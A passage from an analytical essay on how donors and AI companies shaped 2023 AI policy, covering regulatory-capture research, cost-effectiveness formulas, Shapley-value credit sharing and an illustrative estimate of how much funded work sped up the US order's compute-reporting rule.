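The accord raises the possibility that companies were also the main source of the 2023 policies. The best-known research on how they influence American AI policy is *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), by Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande. They interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture, in which an industry steers regulation towards its own interests and away from the public's. Fifteen of the experts mentioned agenda-setting, where companies influence which problems officials think about. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten influence over academics, nine control of information, seven deference to high-status companies, and seven influence over the media.

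The experts were mainly worried that capture would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasised some goals. The first two happened to the network's more demanding proposals. Independent audits and licences disappeared from American policy, and checks by outside bodies disappeared from the EU Act after heavy company lobbying. Industry influence is therefore a good explanation for what is missing from the 2023 policies, but a less obvious one for the reporting rule, which gave the largest companies a new duty and no clear advantage.

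The third worry is more ambiguous. Critics say that OpenAI and its rivals liked to talk about extinction to draw attention away from harms they were already causing. The donors' critics make almost the same complaint about Open Philanthropy. The companies and Open Philanthropy all paid for research, had impressive experts and helped to set the agenda, so these interviews can't show which of them put catastrophic risk on it. The interviews also record only how experts think influence works. Fifteen of the 17 experts brought up agenda-setting, but that doesn't show how much it achieved. The study did not measure influence on any particular clause.

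Jason and Susan Webb Yackee compared about 30 federal rules with almost 1,700 public comments in *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), and found that comments from businesses influenced the final rules while other comments did not. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) examines how public comments on AI policy bring evidence to regulators. GovAI and CNAS used a similar channel when they answered the White House's request for ideas in July 2023. If businesses usually prevail there, the similarity between the order's reporting rule and GovAI's proposal is slightly more impressive. But an executive order does not have to go through the formal comment process, so the 2006 finding may not apply.

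*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that officials are vulnerable because they know they lack expertise and ask the people who have it. In AI, those people often work for the dominant companies. An official who could not call GovAI or RAND in 2023 would probably have called OpenAI, Google or Microsoft more often, rather than gone without advice. Microsoft already had a paper ready that proposed licences and checks on cloud customers.

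Companies have since shown that they can fill the gap. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) notes that OpenAI published a proposal for a complete federal framework the day after a new executive order on AI in June 2026, in the same week that Altman met congressional leaders. In August the White House discussed rules for frontier models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others, and *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) described smaller companies' annoyance at not being informed.

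Even these proposals contain older material. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists the White House voluntary commitments among the existing "building blocks" for a safety system. Khan writes that it would also turn recent state laws into federal law, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses the 10^26 threshold from Biden's revoked order. The threshold, which funded researchers had suggested in July 2023, could therefore return to the federal debate in a company's proposal three years later, when it makes little sense to ask whether the idea belongs to the donors or to industry.

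### Which features depended on the network

Governments would very likely have taken some action on AI in 2023 without the donors. China acted alone, and the G7 leaders began their process in response to ChatGPT. Labelling rules would probably have come too. Companies would probably also have made some promise to test their models, though perhaps only after a serious incident, as in 2026. In that case the donors brought testing forward, possibly by years.

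The features that look most specific to the network are the duty to report training runs above a compute threshold and the attention to models that copy themselves or escape human control. None of the three comparison cases includes the reporting duty. The Chinese measures, the only ones that did not grow out of American policy, also do not address self-replication or loss of control. Self-replication is better evidence of the network's influence, since officials could have arrived at a compute threshold by themselves. Independent testing is weaker evidence, because the network asked for it early and in detail, but companies were willing to promise it whenever they could choose the tester.

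These comparisons rest on three cases that differ in almost every other respect. China has a different political system and different fears, the G7 includes the governments whose policies we are trying to explain, and the accord came three years late, after everyone involved had read the earlier proposals. A better comparison would be a rich democracy that faced ChatGPT in 2023 without access to the funded research, but none existed because the research was free online.

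## Putting numbers on influence

A donor who believes its grants helped produce a policy will want to know how much the grants achieved and whether the money would have done more good elsewhere. Open Philanthropy has published a detailed method for answering such questions with figures, including worked examples from health, farm animal welfare and fundraising. Its review of 2023, however, describes its effect on AI policy without giving figures.

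### How Open Philanthropy estimates the value of a grant

The method starts from a simple formula, which Hickman (2025), in *Guide to Back-of-the-Envelope Calculations for Global Health and Wellbeing*, sets out for grants on health and income:

**value per dollar = benefits per year × years of benefits × chance of success / cost**

For policy work, the number of years is usually the hardest part to estimate. Staff can ask how long a benefit will last, since a new policy might survive only until the next election. Or they can assume that the change would have come eventually and estimate how many years sooner the grant brought it. Their default is a speed-up of five years, with less if others are already working on the problem and more if hardly anyone is.

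If several funders paid for a project, Open Philanthropy takes credit in proportion to its share of the cost. When it can't tell what the others spent, as often happens with advocacy, staff estimate its credit subjectively.

Coefficient Giving's *How We Use Back-of-the-Envelope Calculations in Our Grantmaking* (2025) gives the example of a $350,000 project to validate a handheld scanner that detects lead in paint. Staff estimated that the scanner would, on average, prevent 0.16% of the harm from lead in poorer countries, and valued that reduction at about $3.6 billion a year. They gave the scanner's development 10% of the credit, multiplied by eight years of speed-up, and took 80% of the result as Open Philanthropy's share. This came to about $2.3 billion, or 6,500 times the cost.

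Staff called the 10% and the eight years "important but speculative". They thought the right figure for credit could be anywhere from 5% to 20%, which could halve or double the result.

Estimates of how much a grant speeds up progress can change easily. Open Philanthropy had estimated that a trial of a tuberculosis treatment would bring its adoption forward by one year. More than a year after making the grant, staff thought three years would have been a better guess, partly because the researchers had few other sources of money. They also lowered the chance of success from 40% to 30%. Those two changes alone would more than double the estimated value. The three-year estimate depends on a judgement about what other funders would have done, which the trial can't test.

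### What donors and grantees have claimed about 2023

In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024), Open Philanthropy says its AI grantees "contributed" to the Bletchley summit and the US order. Its second claim, unlike the first, is about what would have happened otherwise: without its efforts to build the field, fewer people with AI experience would have been in a position to help, and "policymakers would have been slower to act".

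Berger does not say how much slower policymakers would have been, which clauses would have changed, or how he reached his conclusion. He calls Open Philanthropy's role in the year's developments "sometimes modest", and he leaves the EU Act off his list of events to which grantees contributed. In the same review, he gives a numerical standard for health grants of roughly a year of healthy life for every $50.

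The contrast partly reflects the difficulty of the subject. Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness* says that its methods are most developed for health and wellbeing, and warns that models can undervalue benefits that are hard to measure, such as policy change. That is a good reason not to invent a precise figure for the US order. But without a figure, outsiders have little to check, because "slower" could mean a week or ten years.

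Founders Pledge, which advises donors, relied on interviews and placement counts to assess Horizon. It reported that Horizon had placed every fellow it had tried to place, more than 50 in all, but thought it was too early to judge confidently how the fellowship affected careers. The number of placements does not show what the fellows changed.

Founders Pledge's *New research and recommendations on Advanced AI* also recommends the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. Founders Pledge's *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community* describes the centre's work as direct advice to senior British officials and policy research. This work could plausibly have influenced the summit or the institute, but the description does not estimate how much.

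Founders Pledge wrote in *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) that capable enough models "force a government response whatever the politics", and that the open question was whether the response would be adequate. If that is right, donors probably didn't determine whether governments acted on AI, though they could still have affected the timing and the details. Founders Pledge evidently thinks those details are fragile, since it gave the Centre for Long-Term Resilience $100,000 for polling and communications to defend Britain's AI safety institutions.

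RAND and the Future of Life Institute didn't quantify their influence in their public claims either. RAND said it had given advice on the US order, and the institute said France agreed with it.

### Dividing credit for a shared result

Even with perfect information about a policy, donors can disagree about how much credit each participant deserves. Suppose that an order needs the White House and a proposal from at least one of two think tanks, A and B, and that both think tanks send one. The rules in this example are much simpler than those for the real US order.

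If think tank A had sent nothing, the White House would have used think tank B's proposal, and vice versa, so each think tank has zero counterfactual influence. The White House has all of it, because without the White House there would have been no order. This seems unfair to the think tanks, since the order needed a proposal and they supplied the only two.

The Shapley value, a formula from cooperative game theory, gives a different answer. Each party's credit is the value it adds when the parties join one at a time, averaged over every possible sequence. In each sequence, the party whose arrival makes the order possible adds the value.

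| Order of joining | Whose arrival makes the order possible |
|---|---|
| White House, A, B | A |
| White House, B, A | B |
| A, White House, B | White House |
| B, White House, A | White House |
| A, B, White House | White House |
| B, A, White House | White House |

The White House completes the group in four of the six cases, so it gets 2/3 of the credit. A and B get 1/6 each.

Now suppose the order needs the White House and both think tanks. Removing any of the three would prevent it, so each can truthfully say the order would not exist without its work. But a donor who adds up their three impact reports will count three orders when there was only one. Shapley values avoid this double counting by giving each party 1/3 of the credit.

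Open Philanthropy sometimes deals with the problem more simply. In one worked example, it gave an animal welfare group 80% of the credit for some national campaigns and another organisation 20%. The shares add up to 100%, but they depend on the judgement of whoever assigns them.

In *Shapley values*, Sempere (2019) recommends dividing credit by the Shapley value because the shares always add up to the total and equivalent parties get equal credit. Newton and Leibniz, for example, would each have invented calculus without the other, and the Shapley value gives them half the credit each.

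The shares also depend on who counts as a separate party. If the White House in the first example were three offices that all had to agree, each think tank's share would fall from 1/6 to 1/20. Sempere found a similar effect in a made-up vaccination programme. Treating the government as ten necessary agencies instead of one cut a charity's credit from 250,000 vaccinations to about 45,000, though the charity had done the same work.

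How we group the parties matters for the US order because Good Ventures gave money to both RAND and CNAS. Suppose that in the first example a single donor had paid for both proposals, and neither would have existed otherwise. Removing either think tank would change nothing, but removing the donor's money would prevent the order. The donor and its grantees would get half the Shapley credit if treated as one party, whereas the two think tanks get a combined 1/3 as separate parties.

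We can't use Shapley values to find out whether the White House needed the think tanks, because the formula requires us to work out first what each combination of parties would have done. If officials had a 50% chance of issuing the same order with no proposal, each think tank's share of the credit would be 1/12 instead of 1/6. If they were certain to issue it anyway, the think tanks would get no credit.

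*Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* calls the Shapley value the "indisputably correct" way to think about counterfactual value when people cooperate. That goes too far if the question is what to fund next. Suppose the order needs all three parties, and the White House and A have already committed. A donor deciding whether to pay for B should count the whole order as the grant's gain, because the order will fail without B. Using B's Shapley share would undervalue the grant by two-thirds.

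Counterfactual estimates can also mislead donors who are choosing at the same time. In one of Sempere's examples, Alice and Bob each have $1,000. They can jointly fund a project that produces 15 units of good, or each fund a separate project that produces 10. Each can claim all 15 units from the joint project, which looks better than 10, but the separate projects would produce 20 in total. They could avoid this mistake by discussing their plans, or by using Shapley values, which credit each of them with only 7.5 units for the joint project.

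### A speed-up estimate for the reporting rule

Two guesses are enough to put a number on Berger's claim about slower policymakers. One example is the clause of the US order that required developers to report large training runs. Trump revoked the order after about 14.7 months.

Let *p* be the chance that Biden would have adopted the clause even without the funded work, and let *m* be the number of months later that he would have done so. Assume that Trump would have revoked it on the same day in either case. On average, the funded work then added this much time:

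**extra months = (1 − p) × 14.7 + p × m**

The first part covers the possibility that Biden would never have adopted the clause without the funded work, in which case that work accounts for the entire time it was in force. The second covers the possibility that the clause would only have come later. All the percentages and delays in the table are invented.

| Chance that the clause would have come anyway | One month later | Six months later | Twelve months later |
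|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.4 extra months | 6.9 | 12.3 |
| 50% | 7.9 | 10.4 | 13.4 |
| 10% | 13.3 | 13.8 | 14.4 |

The largest of the nine estimates is six times the smallest, and Berger's statement is compatible with all of them. The table shows when disagreement about the delay matters. If the clause had only a 10% chance of coming anyway, the delay hardly matters because it changes the answer by about a month, but it matters far more if that chance was 90%.

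Staff would be wrong to count all five years of Open Philanthropy's default speed-up as benefits here, since the order lasted less than 15 months. They would avoid this mistake by following Hickman's advice to consider how long a policy will survive. In the model, all delays longer than 14.7 months have the same effect, because Biden would have left office before the clause arrived.

The cutoff also leaves out later effects. California's 2025 law uses the same 10^26 threshold, so the clause may have had some influence after Trump revoked it. The British institute is still testing models, so it would need a separate calculation.

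The table also assumes that officials got the clause from funded work. Suppose the chance of this is between 20% and 80%, and the donor deserves between 10% and 50% of the credit for the extra time. With these invented ranges, the donor gets credit for about a day and a half of the clause at the low end and nearly six months at the high end, which is about 120 times as much.

Multiplying by a share of credit also changes what the number means. The extra months estimate how much sooner the clause came, or how much longer it lasted, because of the funded work. If the donor is credited with 10% of those months, the result is its share of the credit and no longer an estimate of how much time would have been lost without its money. Open Philanthropy's estimate for the lead scanner combines effect and credit in the same way. This may be reasonable for comparing grants, but the result is easy to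 misread as a claim about what the money changed.

### Arguments over whether to use such estimates

The best argument for these estimates is that donors have to choose anyway. A foundation with $10 million can't fund every think tank, malaria programme and vaccine trial that asks. If it refuses to write down its guesses, it will still act on them, and nobody else can point out any that are absurd. Open Philanthropy also uses optimistic and pessimistic versions of its calculations to see which assumptions could change a decision, and it weighs other evidence, such as a grantee's track record.

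Such calculations work better when people agree on what they are measuring. In *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars*, Clancy estimates the value of one year in which American income per person grows by 2.1% instead of 2%. The gain is about $90 a year for each person, or $765 billion over 25 years and 340 million people. Adding the value of slightly longer lives brings the total to about $1.2 trillion. Readers may dispute the inputs, but dollars and years of life are familiar units.

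There is no comparable unit for valuing a month of reports on AI training runs. To a donor worried about catastrophe, most of their value lies in a small reduction, of unknown size, in the chance of a disaster. Two people could agree on how many months of reports the donors had added and still disagree by several powers of ten about their value.

Even "improvement" is hard to define. *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* asked what an improvement of five percentage points in US AI policy would be worth. One commenter thought a grantmaker with $8 million might achieve it, since the best think tanks were asking for $2 million to $5 million and seemed influential. Another called the 5% "very badly defined" and said that 32.5 good explanatory videos would probably be enough, because the government had almost no competence on extreme AI risks to begin with.

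Comparing grants directly avoids the need to choose a unit. In *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, Sempere (2022) asked six researchers to judge the relative value of nine large grants. The method can produce a quick ranking or reveal where people disagree. For important decisions, though, Sempere recommended slower approaches, such as modelling how each grant was supposed to have its effect. A ranking also can't show whether any of the grants was worth making.

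False precision is a risk here too, because these estimates multiply several guesses together. Open Philanthropy's record of predictions partly addresses this concern. According to Hickman, a review of about 1,000 predictions found that its staff were fairly well calibrated but slightly optimistic. Events they gave about a 40% chance happened about 35% of the time. This is good evidence that they can predict observable outcomes, such as whether a project reaches its next stage. It is much weaker evidence for their estimates of how much a grant sped up a change, because nobody can check when the change would have come without the grant.

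Looking only at success stories also exaggerates the advocates' skill and makes each success seem cheaper than it was. Coefficient Giving's *The Track Record of Policy-Oriented Philanthropy* notes that many claimed successes involve diffuse effects over ten years or more, such as Atlantic Philanthropies' role in preparing the way for American health reform.

Suppose a donor pays for five campaigns at $2 million each, and only one succeeds, bringing a rule forward by ten months. The successful campaign cost $200,000 for each month gained, but the cost rises to $1 million a month when the failures are included. Open Philanthropy's formula allows for failure if staff estimate the chance of success before making the grant, but an evaluator who starts from the US order already knows which campaign succeeded. A fair account would also include the cost of campaigning for licensing, which failed.

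Averages per dollar can also mislead because a donation's benefits may not be proportional to its size. In *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, Côté and Steuwer (2022) argue that the usual methods of assessing charities depend on an assumption about the size of their benefits that is false in many contexts. They call this the problem of marginalism. The problem seems especially likely to arise in policy work, because a donor who adds 1% to a think tank's budget does not get 1% more of a reporting rule. The extra money may have no effect, or it may pay for the one researcher who answers an official's question in time.

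Some effects may also be negative. *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger 2025) called policy progress in 2024 "disappointing" and described a new, well-organised lobby against AI safety regulation. Berger wondered whether safety advocates had helped to provoke it by overstepping in avoidable ways, though he thought the growing economic stakes easily explained some of the opposition. If they did, an estimate for the whole of the donors' AI policy work should subtract any harm from the backlash, which the table of extra months does not include.

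Open Philanthropy could make its claims about 2023 easier to test without calculating a return on investment. Its staff record predictions about the grants they make, so it could publish any they made about funding CSET, Horizon and RAND. Those predictions would show what the donors expected from these grants before anyone knew there would be an executive order.
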